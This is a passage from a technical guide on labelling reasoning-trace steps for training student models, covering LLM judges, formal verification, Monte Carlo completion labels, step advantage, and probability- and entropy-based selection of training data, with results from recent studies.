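A judge that approves everything has $e = 0$ and scores zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, averaged 87.9. Both models date from 2024, and a developer would use a stronger judge today.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had people check the judge's explanations, and counted a judgment as accurate only if both the verdict and the explanation were correct. By this standard, o1 judged 96.3% of steps accurately and GPT-4o 66.8%.

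Yang and colleagues also gave their judge rules for steps that follow a mistake, which long traces often contain. A step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong, while a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as right. Many earlier verifiers had been trained only on the steps up to the first error. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are trained to score each step, on solutions with correct final answers. The best model accepted 98% of the solutions that contained no errors and 88% of those that contained a corrected mistake. The weakest accepted 79% and 27%. A verifier like the weakest one would reject many good traces from a teacher that corrects itself.

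### Checking a step formally

A program can check some steps with certainty. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, explain the method with a small logic problem. The premises are that $A$ implies $B$, that $B$ implies $C$, and that $A$ is true. Suppose the first step of a solution concludes $B$ from $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$". The program combines what the step relies on with the opposite of its conclusion, and looks for truth values that satisfy everything at once:

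$$(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$$

No such values exist, so the step is valid. The second step concludes $C$ from $B$ and "$A$ implies $B$", which gives

$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$$

This holds when $B$ is true and $C$ is false, so the step is invalid. Its conclusion is still true, because $C$ follows from a premise the step didn't use. Checking the final answer would miss this error.

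Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps in this way, half of them wrong. They used Z3, an automatic solver, for logic problems and Isabelle, a proof assistant, for school-level word problems. They then trained two small models on the labels and tested them on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench. After training, their scores for separating correct steps from wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

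The training set's solutions were written in a formal language, and Kamoi and colleagues kept the mathematics simple to make checking easier. A trace in English must first be translated into a formal language, and the program then checks only the translation. In the running example, a few lines of code can confirm that $7^{12}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. To check that the step follows from Fermat's theorem, the code must also represent the theorem and its conditions.

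### Completing the solution from a step

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, introduced a method that needs no judge, only the correct final answer. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to that answer. To estimate it, they gave a model, the *completer*, the solution up to and including the step, and had it finish the solution $N$ times. This is called Monte Carlo estimation, a general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. If the completions end in the answers $A_1, \dots, A_N$ and the correct answer is $A^*$, the step can receive a hard label or a soft one:

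$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_j = A^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[A_j = A^*]$$

If three of eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because each attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. For the same reason, a student that guesses among 13 remainders can pass any test that requires only one success. Soft labels instead moved closer to the human judgments as the number of completions grew.

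*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that applies the method with much less computation. To find the first error in a wrong solution, OmegaPRM completes the solution from its midpoint. If any completion succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It repeats this process on the chosen half until it locates the error. With $k$ completions at each point, a solution of $M$ steps needs on the order of $k \log M$ completions instead of $kM$. OmegaPRM also stores its completions and searches them for further errors. For the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step in turn.

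Even when a teacher's trace has no errors, the same search can find a step that makes a large difference to the student. Suppose the student succeeds less than half the time from the problem alone and more than half the time from near the end of a 150-step trace. Repeated halving then takes about eight measurements to find a place where the success rate crosses 50%. However, the search finds only one such place, and sampling noise can send it to the wrong half.

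### How the labels compare with human judgment

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the most informative comparison of these methods. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each with their own models, and split the solutions at blank lines. For the comparison they used 860,000 of these solutions. They labelled the steps once by Monte Carlo estimation, with eight completions per step, and once with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 solutions from PRM800K, whose steps people had graded. The F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

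| Source of the training labels | Solutions | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on the easiest problems and the worst on the hardest, where the completer fails more often. The comparison with the judge is fair because the judge and the Monte Carlo method labelled the same solutions. The human labels came with different solutions, which may explain part of their advantage. Human annotators also disagree with each other. According to Kamoi and colleagues, ProcessBench discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators did not agree well enough.

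The ranking reversed when the researchers used the three models to pick the best of eight solutions. Average accuracy was 65.9% with Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test counts a right answer as a success even when the steps behind it are wrong. When they manually checked solutions with right answers, many had faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A verifier that is good at choosing answers can therefore still be poor at judging steps.

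They then used *consensus filtering*, keeping only solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels marked the same step as the first error. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on this subset did clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

It is less clear how many successes a step should need to be marked correct. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better than hard ones, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. When they required more than one success in eight, their results worsened as the requirement rose. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 completions per step on problems involving images, concluded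 that steps marked correct after very few successes act like mislabelled ones. These findings are compatible because a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs can have the same success rate as a correct step on a problem that is nearly too hard for it, so no threshold will separate them.

Taking more samples does not solve this problem. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the count, such as three successes in eight, instead of treating 0.375 as the true rate, because sampling again could give a different count. This is good practice, but it accounts only for random variation in the samples. An estimate from a thousand completions would be precise but could still be wrong about whether the step is correct.

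### How the completer affects the label

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where these errors occur. They used four different completers to label every step of the solutions in ProcessBench, and compared the first error according to these labels with the first error people had marked. They also had each completer attempt each problem 16 times from the beginning, and called its success rate its *self-confidence*. The labels often placed the error too early on problems that the completer rarely solved, probably because it failed even after correct steps. In other cases the labels placed the error too late, because the completer had corrected it. For the stronger of the two models they discuss in detail, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

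*Athena* (Shuai Wang, Zhenhua Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a completer recovering from a false step. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution so far wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from there, gets fractions for the two numbers, and gives a wrong answer. A strong completer applies the requirement that the numbers be whole, tries the factors 19 and 7, and correctly answers 205. Because of this success, the false step would get a hard label of 1.

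Shuai Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agreed. On steps from 50 PRM800K problems, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's 83.4%. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. Because the labels are binary, exactly one completer is right whenever they disagree, so these accuracies correspond to agreement on about 70% of the steps. The method therefore discards about 30% of the labels, probably not at random.

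Agreement between completers of similar size is not much higher. Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model label the same 1,000 solutions. The two models gave the same hard label to 79% of the steps and agreed less on longer solutions.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, had a language model read every completion that reached the right answer. If a completion got there by correcting the step being labeled, they counted it as a failure for that step. Across seven completers, hard labels matched human labels on 61 to 67% of PRM800K steps without this check, and on 67 to 71% with it when they used the larger of two judge models. The check doesn't correct the labels of correct steps from which the completer fails to reach the right answer.

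Ding and colleagues tried to remove the completer's influence by arithmetic. If $c$ is the success rate after a step and $S$ is the completer's self-confidence on the problem, the corrected label is

$$\min\left(\frac{c}{S},\, 1\right)$$

If a completer solves a problem 30% of the time both from the start and after the step, the step's corrected label is 1. They applied this correction only to the last few steps before the apparent error and used hard labels elsewhere. A model trained on 197,000 solutions labelled this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. They also report an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the same base model when prompted to judge solutions, so most of that gain may come from having trained the model at all.

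### When dependence on the student is useful

Xie's and Shuai Wang's groups both argue that the correctness of a step should not depend on which model completes the solution. They are right about correctness, but a developer labeling competence wants to measure that dependence. Suppose a large model reaches the answer in all 16 completions from a correct step, and the student reaches it in only three. The student's failures are noise when judging whether the step is correct, but they show that this student usually can't use it.

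Several choices that improve correctness labels are therefore wrong for competence labels. Peiyi Wang and colleagues got better labels from completers that had already trained on the problems, but a competence test has to use the student as it is before fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues' correction removes differences in ability, which a competence label should keep. Consensus filtering discards a solution when the judge approves a step from which every completion fails, yet such steps may be among the most important in the data for a developer choosing what to teach. It is better to record the verifier's verdict and the student's success rate separately than to keep only the cases where they agree.

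The success rate after a step is still hard to interpret on its own. A student that reaches the answer in 15 of 16 completions may have benefited from the step, or it may solve the problem nearly every time without it.

### Comparing success before and after the step

The remedy is to have the student complete the solution from two places, first from the prefix without the step and then from the prefix with the step added. The two success rates can combine in four ways:

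| Success before the step | Success after it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The student can't use the step, or something else is missing |
| Low | High | The step supplies something the student rarely finds and can use |
| High | High | The student can do without the step, or would often write it itself |
| High | Low | The step is false, or it leads the student away from a method that works |

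A step can be within the student's competence even if the success rate is low both before and after it. If the teacher had written "13 is prime", almost any student could have produced that line, but it wouldn't help a student that doesn't know Fermat's theorem find the remainder of $7^{100}$. The obstacle may come later in the trace, so the developer should also look at the success rates after the next few steps.

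A rise from low to high is the clearest sign of a useful step. Such a step makes a good hint or a good place to cut a partial solution. It may also be worth teaching, but only if the student can learn to produce it, which the test doesn't measure.

The result is most ambiguous when both rates are high, because the student might be able to write the step unaided, use another method, or get all it needs from an earlier step. Once the running example has reached $7^{12} \equiv 1$ and $100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$, a student may finish so reliably that step 3 makes no visible difference, although the teacher's solution depends on it. Similarly, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when a single important step was deleted from finished reasoning, the model could often recover the answer from the remaining steps. Ending the prefix just before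 the step prevents later text from helping the student, but earlier text can still help.

When a student succeeds less often after reading a step, the developer should first check whether the step is correct. If it is, the step may belong to a method that the student doesn't know. For example, the step "7 is a primitive root modulo 13" is correct, and it means that the powers of 7 produce every remainder from 1 to 12. A student that would have succeeded by listing the powers might abandon the list after reading this step and fail.

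The last step of a trace usually contains the answer, so a high success rate after it means very little. After step 4 of the example, the student only has to copy the 9.

### What the rise from 6 to 15 shows

In the running example, the student wrote step 1 in none of 16 samples, and in ten of them it started listing the powers of 7. Suppose the developer lets the samples run to the end, and six of the ten lists reach the correct remainder while all the other samples fail. The developer then adds step 1 to the prompt and draws 16 new completions, and 15 are correct.

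The rate rises 56 percentage points, from 37.5% to 93.8%. With so few samples, a 95% interval for the increase runs from roughly 24 to 76 points, so the increase is clear but its size is uncertain. Smaller effects take far more samples to detect. A developer would need nearly 400 completions from each place to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

The six early successes show that the student can solve the problem, but not that it could sometimes derive step 1. In all six, the student used the list of powers and did not mention the theorem or state that $7^{12} \equiv 1$ before going on.

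The relation between the two abilities can be written down. Let $b$ be the success rate before the step and $a$ the rate after it. Let $c$ be the rate at which the student writes an equivalent step next, and $r$ its success rate when it writes something else. If the student does as well after its own version of the step as after the teacher's, then

$$b = c\,a + (1-c)\,r$$

With $a = 0.94$, the observed $b = 0.375$ fits two different students equally well. One writes the step 40% of the time and otherwise always fails ($c = 0.4$, $r = 0$). The other never writes the step and succeeds by another method 37.5% of the time ($c = 0$, $r = 0.375$). We can't tell these students apart from their final answers, so someone has to read the completions or have a model match their first steps against the teacher's.

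The equation does give an upper limit. Since $r$ can't be negative,

$$c \le \frac{b}{a}$$

In the example the limit is 40%, which is not much help. But if the student had failed in nearly every completion started before the step and succeeded in nearly every one started after it, the limit would be close to zero. The developer could then conclude, without comparing any wording, that the student rarely writes the step. The limit applies to the step the student writes next, since a step that appears later in the completion contributes to $r$.

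### Step advantage and the choice of completer

Reinforcement learning has a name for this difference in success rates. The *advantage* of a step is the expected success after taking it minus the expected success before. In simplified notation, the definition that Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use is

$$A(p, s) = Q(p, s) - V(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prefix and $s$ is the step. $Q$ is the completing model's success rate with the step, and $V$ is its success rate without it. $V$ is also the average of $Q$ over the steps the model might write next. So when the student completes the solution, a positive advantage means the student is more likely to succeed after the teacher's step than it would be, on average, after its own next step.

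Setlur and colleagues argue that rewards for steps during search and training should be based on the advantage instead of on $Q$ alone. In one of their examples, ranking by $Q$ alone puts a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points above a step that raises it by 20, because the first started from a more promising position. A soft Monte Carlo label has the same defect.

They also recommend measuring the advantage with a different model from the one in training, which they call the *prover*. A prover that is too weak fails with or without the step, and one that is too strong succeeds either way, so both give an advantage near zero. For example, a step that only restates the question gets no credit with a capable prover, because the prover would have succeeded without it.

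In the running example, the measured effect of a step shrinks quickly as the prover gets stronger. Setlur and colleagues built provers that make $K$ attempts and keep the best, which succeed with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$ if they always identify the best attempt. With one attempt, step 1 raises the student's success rate by 56 points. With four attempts, the rate before the step is already $1 - 0.625^4 \approx 85\%$, so the rise is only 15 points. With 32 attempts, both rates are almost exactly 100%, and the step appears to contribute nothing. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with a small Gemma model, four attempts gave better search results than two or 32.

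The reasons for computing advantages with another model don't apply to competence labels. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a model with its own advantages adds nothing, because the standard training method already uses them. A developer labelling a trace wants to measure one student, so the measurement should come from single attempts by that student. If the student fails from every point in the trace, the advantages will all be near zero, and the developer will have to rely on the student's next steps instead.

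A related test takes less compute because it doesn't complete the solution. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) measures how much a step changes the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer, which requires only one scoring pass before the step and one after it. However, the score applies to answering immediately, with no further reasoning. Step 1 might hardly change the probability of writing "9" at once, even if it makes the remaining work easy.

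### Sharing the completions

Completing solutions takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues needed about 23,000 hours on A100 AI chips to label nearly a million steps with eight completions each from a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a trace of 150 steps with 16 completions per step would take about seven hours on one chip.

A developer can sample fewer completions by using them more than once. The success rate after one step is also the rate before the next, so a trace of 150 steps requires measurements at 151 places, not 300. Each completion also begins with the student's own next step, so the developer can compare that step with the teacher's and get the "derivable in context" rate from the same samples as the success rate before the step. For a long trace, it makes sense to take short samples at every step first, then complete the solution only around the steps the student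 rarely writes.

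## Scoring a step by the probability the student gives its text

Separate questions, sampled steps and completed solutions all require the student to write something. It is much cheaper to show the student the teacher's trace and record how probable it finds each token. For a step $s_i$ of $n$ tokens, the average log probability is

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(s_i^t \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, s_i^1,\dots,s_i^{t-1})$$

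where $s_i^t$ is the step's $t$-th token. An average of −0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 61%, because $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The student scores every step in one pass over the trace, and nobody has to judge whether two steps are equivalent.

Some researchers make this measure part of the definition of competence. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, call a trace "reachable" if the student assigns it high probability.

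### What a low score leaves open

The probability of the teacher's text is related to the rate at which the student can derive the step. That rate, $c_i$, counts every wording that a judge would accept, and the teacher's wording is one of them. If the student samples at temperature 1 and the score includes the token that ends the step, then

$$c_i = \sum_{s\,\text{equivalent to}\,s_i} P(s \mid \text{prefix}) \;\ge\; P(s_i \mid \text{prefix}) = e^{n\ell_i}$$

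A high total probability guarantees that the step is derivable in context. If the student gives the whole line "$7^4 \equiv 9$" a probability of 0.8, it will write an equivalent line at least 80% of the time. But a step can also be derivable when its total probability is low. A sentence of 20 tokens that average a log-probability of −0.5 has a total probability of about one in 22,000, yet the student might write some version of it every time.

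A step can score low for at least two reasons besides a lack of competence. Its wording may be unusual, as in "a century is eight dozen and four", or the teacher may have picked one of many good continuations. Suppose the teacher writes "basically" at a point where the student gives 20 words a probability of 5% each. The log probability of "basically" is then −3.0. If the teacher writes elsewhere that a remainder is 9, and the student gives 95% to 4 and 5% to 9, the 9 also scores −3.0. The student could easily have written the sentence with "basically", but it would get the remainder wrong 19 times out of 20.

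An average can also hide a low score on the one token that matters. If 59 tokens of a step score −0.1 each and the decisive number scores −5, the step averages −0.18, which looks excellent even though the student would write that number less than 1% of the time. The lowest token score in each step is therefore worth recording as well as the average.

### Choosing among whole responses

Most of the evidence on this score comes from a different task, which is choosing among several correct solutions to the same problem. GRAPE, a method that Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced, picks the response that the student finds most probable. For a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, the per-token version of the score is

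$$G(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model learns most of its abilities in pretraining, and that a comparatively small set of unfamiliar text can distort them. They collected roughly ten extra responses to each of about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic tasks, using models from several families. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics tests after training on the responses GRAPE chose, 38.8% after training on responses from the strongest teacher (405 billion parameters), and 31.7% after training on three times as many responses picked at random.

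Those responses were fairly short, but Just and colleagues tested the same rule on reasoning traces that could exceed 12,000 tokens. They began with one teacher at a time, divided its responses into thirds by their score $G$, and trained the student on each third separately. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the student's average accuracy was 32.0% after training on the least probable third, 34.9% on the middle third and 38.2% on the most probable third. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the figures were 29.2%, 33.8% and 36.8%. The student had scored 35.3% before training, so only the most probable third improved its accuracy with either teacher. This fits the idea that training on text the student would be unlikely to write harms it, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar content from that of unfamiliar style.

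The rule failed when the researchers compared three teachers. Students of 7 and 32 billion parameters gave the highest probability to Qwen3-32B's traces, but training on those traces gave the lowest accuracy, and training on QwQ-32B's gave the highest. When the researchers pooled all three teachers' solutions and picked one per problem, the 32-billion-parameter student did worse when trained on the most probable solutions (63.2%) than on random ones (65.1%).

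### Scoring each step on a short window

Just and colleagues blame the reversal partly on repetition, which makes later text easier to predict. The effect was largest for Qwen3-32B, whose traces are long and repetitive. Filler words are the other problem, because long traces contain many of them. Words such as "Okay" and "So" accounted for 42% of the token probability in the whole-response score, compared with 31% for mathematical symbols.

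Their remedy is to show the student only the problem and the $k$ steps immediately before the one it is scoring:

$$L(s_i) = \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log p_\theta(s_i^t \mid x, s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1}, s_i^1,\dots,s_i^{t-1})$$

The score of a trace is the average of $L(s_i)$ over its steps, so a wordy step counts no more than a brief one. Computing it takes one pass per step instead of one per trace. With the new score, filler words fell to 19% of the probability and mathematical symbols rose to 49%.

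The new score also ranked the three teachers correctly, and 200 problems were enough to do so. For the 32-billion-parameter student, training on the best-scoring solution to each problem gave 72.6%, 9.4 points more than training on the most probable one and 7.5 more than picking at random. It was only 0.7 points more than training on QwQ-32B's solutions alone, so most of the benefit could come from choosing the right teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, selecting solutions by the local score gave 9.1 points more than selecting by the whole-response score, although the training problems were all mathematical.

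The method changes both the window and the weighting of steps. Just and colleagues separated the two in one experiment by varying the window while still averaging over steps. With 5 to 25% of the preceding steps visible, the scores ranked the teachers correctly. As the window grew to 75%, the wrong order returned, so the short window restored the correct ranking.

They explain this by arguing that students recombine familiar steps instead of copying whole solutions. In their data, steps from test solutions had close matches among the training steps, with an average similarity of 0.935, while whole solutions averaged 0.760. This comparison is weaker support than it looks, because short texts have less room to differ and a training set contains far more steps than solutions.

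Independent comparisons found much smaller benefits. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (January 2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers. They measured how well different scores predicted the order of the results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The whole-response score reached 0.49 on average and the local score 0.51. A quality score based on word frequencies, which ignores the student, reached 0.65, and their proposed ratio of token rank to improbability reached 0.86.

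Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, used a similar pool, with 33 solutions to each of 5,000 problems, and selected one per problem. Their accuracies count a test problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so they are not comparable with Just and colleagues' figures. Differences within a row are what matter:

| Study | Student | Random choice | Most probable response | Best local score |
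|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7% | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Just and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 65.1% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.4% | 46.4% | 49.5% |
| Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.8% | 31.6% | 33.5% |

In the last three rows, the local score beats random choice by less than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. The whole-response score is also less consistent than it appears in the table, because in Yang and colleagues' pool it slightly beat random choice for four of five students.

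Yu, Zhao and colleagues' own method selects traces whose loss should fall quickly in training, and it gave the best results for all three students. Yet the 7-billion-parameter student gave the tokens in the selected traces an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the whole pool. Where the student was wrong, it had concentrated its probability on a few close alternatives. Text to which a student gives a low probability can evidently be good training material, so a low score alone doesn't justify discarding a step.

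The short window has another drawback for a competence label. In the running example, a one-step window would show the student "$100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$" when it scores "So $7^{100} \equiv 7^4$", but would hide $7^{12} \equiv 1$, on which the inference depends. A low score would then reflect the missing premise. Scoring the step both with the short window and with all the earlier steps is more informative. If the step's probability drops sharply without the early steps, someone can check whether it uses an earlier result or merely repeats it. Just and colleagues also warn that a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can still score well.

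### Why long steps score better

In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (April 2026), Wang, Miao and colleagues identified a bias that affects both scores. They generated 16,000 solutions to 800 problems with four teachers, then used a small Qwen model to select a quarter of them under each of several probability-based rules. Every rule favored solutions with more tokens per step.

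The first token of a step lowers the average log-probability of short steps more than long ones. A step can begin in many ways, so even a sensible first token tends to be improbable, and the tokens after it are easier to predict. In one example, the first token of the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" had a log-probability of −6.69, and the step averaged −2.15. A 67-token step that also began with "But again" averaged −0.41.

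Suppose the first token of a step scores −6 and every other token −0.4. The average for a step of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{-6 - 0.4(n-1)}{n} = -0.4 - \frac{5.6}{n}$$

An 8-token step averages a log probability of −1.1 per token, and a 60-token step about −0.49. If the threshold were −0.8, every step shorter than 14 tokens would fail and every longer one would pass, although all of them are equally predictable after the first token. Yet the short step is about a billion times more probable as a complete text, with a total log probability of −8.8 compared with −29.6 for the long one.

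Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one leaves out the first token of every step. For a trace of $m$ tokens in $p$ steps, the score becomes

$$D = \frac{1}{m-p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{t=2}^{|s_i|}\log p_\theta(s_i^t \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, s_i^1,\dots,s_i^{t-1})$$

Both steps in the example now score −0.4. The other correction keeps the first tokens and estimates the effect of their number. If $F$ is the average log probability of the first tokens and $Z = p/m$ is their share of all tokens, a linear regression fits

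$$G = \beta_1 F + \beta_2 D + \gamma Z + \epsilon$$

over all the traces, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The corrected score is $G - \gamma Z$. The fitted $\gamma$ was −0.68 overall and ranged from −0.23 to −1.28 depending on the teacher.

They trained four students on two datasets. Leaving out the first token raised average accuracy by 6.28 points over the local score of Just and colleagues, and the regression raised it by 9.08. The regression's gain was 12.1 points on the smaller dataset and 6.1 on the larger.

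These gains are weaker evidence for scoring by probability than they seem. Wang and colleagues also trained students on the solutions with the *lowest* score after the regression correction, and these gave better results than the solutions with the highest local score for all four students on all four mathematics tests they report. Choosing the highest corrected score instead of the lowest added between 0.8 and 6.4 points. Much of the improvement must therefore come from no longer favouring long steps, and Wang and colleagues note that the uncorrected rules also drew too heavily on a single teacher.

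It is also unclear why the regression does better. With $\gamma = -0.68$, it changes the two averages in the example from −1.10 and −0.49 to about −1.02 and −0.48, which leaves about 88% of the difference between them.

Neither correction transfers directly to competence labels. The student often has to decide what to do at the start of a step. In "By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12} \equiv 1$", leaving out "By" removes part of the evidence about whether the student would think of the theorem. It is better to compare steps of similar length and report the opening tokens separately from the rest.

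### Using entropy to read a low probability

Entropy helps to explain a low score. The entropy $H_t$ has the same formula as for clusters of sampled answers, but it uses the student's probabilities for every possible token at position $t$.

For the 20 equally likely words in the earlier example, the entropy is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. For the remainder, where the student gives 95% to one number and 5% to another, it is about 0.2. Low probability marks an open choice when the entropy is high, because the student spreads its probability over many options, and a conflict when the entropy is low, because the student puts most of its probability on something else.

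*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between an unlikely word choice and a mistake with a sentence that contains "essentially" and ends in a number. "Essentially" has a low probability because "basically" would have done as well, so the low probability is no sign of a mistake. A wrong number at the end would be a mistake, but probability alone can fail to distinguish it from a harmless choice of words.

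*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) calls the second kind of token a "confident conflict". A model's own samples contain few of them, since a model that gives one token a high probability usually samples that token, but they are common in solutions that someone else wrote. Diao and colleagues reported that these tokens cause much of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities. When they excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy from the loss, the damage nearly disappeared.

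Their full method multiplies each token's loss by its entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde H_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\log 20}$$

The method computes the entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens to save memory, and the division scales the result to between 0 and 1. In the example, the choice among 20 words keeps its full weight, while the conflicting remainder gets a weight of about 0.07. Tokens that the student confidently predicts also get a low weight, but they contribute almost nothing to the loss anyway.

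Diao and colleagues trained three students on 19,000 correct solutions from a much larger Qwen model. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, followed by averages on three tests of general ability:

| Student | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
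| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

The new method kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics and avoided between a third and four-fifths of the loss in general performance. The 32-billion-parameter model is the most convincing case, because it had the most to learn. It gained 21.7 points in mathematics, against 22.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost 1.1 points in general performance instead of 3.2. A penalty for departing from the original model, similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues used for facts, did worse for this model in both mathematics and general performance.

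A student can still benefit from learning text that conflicts with its confident predictions. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy altogether, the smallest student scored 65.6 in mathematics, below its score before training. They also acknowledge that their method preserves a student's errors when the student is confidently wrong. For example, a student that is sure 49 divided by 13 leaves a remainder of 11 would barely learn from a teacher who writes the correct answer, 10.

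Yu, Wei and colleagues use entropy differently. Their method, RankTuner, compares the rank of the teacher's token among the student's predictions with the rank expected given the student's uncertainty. If two tokens have equal probability, it gives *more* weight to the one in conflict. For mathematics, however, they also multiply each weight by the token's probability, so a token in conflict still gets less weight than an ordinary one.

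On MATH-500, entropy-adaptive and ordinary fine-tuning both lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 65.1% to about 55%, while RankTuner raised it to 72.4%. An older method that gives more weight to probable tokens, without considering entropy, reached 70.9%. Most of RankTuner's advantage may therefore come from reducing the influence of improbable tokens in general.

In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) exclude from fine-tuning the tokens with the *highest* entropy and those where the student has already moved furthest from its original predictions. They want to preserve the variety of the student's solutions for later reinforcement learning. With 3,000 training traces, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 41.7% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 41.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 32 attempts, it solved 68.4%, compared with 63.3%.

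These methods differ in which tokens they have the student learn from, partly because one aims to protect general ability, another to raise accuracy and the third to keep the output varied. A developer labelling steps needs entropy only to indicate what kind of low score a token has, which it does imperfectly. Diao and colleagues illustrate a conflict with a training text that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron". The student may be confident about the word "ball" without disagreeing about the object. The developer can also check the student's preferred token, since a synonym suggests a difference in wording and a different number suggests a difference in content.

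### When the score can replace sampling

The score can serve as a competence label when the total probability of the step's text is above the threshold, which mostly happens with short equations and results. If the student gives the line "$7^{100} \equiv 7^4$" a total probability of 0.75, the step passes a 70% threshold without the uncertainty that remained after 11 matches in 16 samples. As with any test that starts from the teacher's prefix, a pass doesn't show that the student would reach the line on its own, or that it could do the calculation if the prefix had not already stated the result.

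For longer steps, a developer can score just the token that carries the result. In "$7^4 \equiv 100 \equiv 9$", the probability of "9" shows how often the student would finish the line that way. This tests only the last reduction, since the teacher has already multiplied 10 by 10. The student may also prefer another correct form, such as −4, so the developer still needs to check the alternatives when the probability is low.

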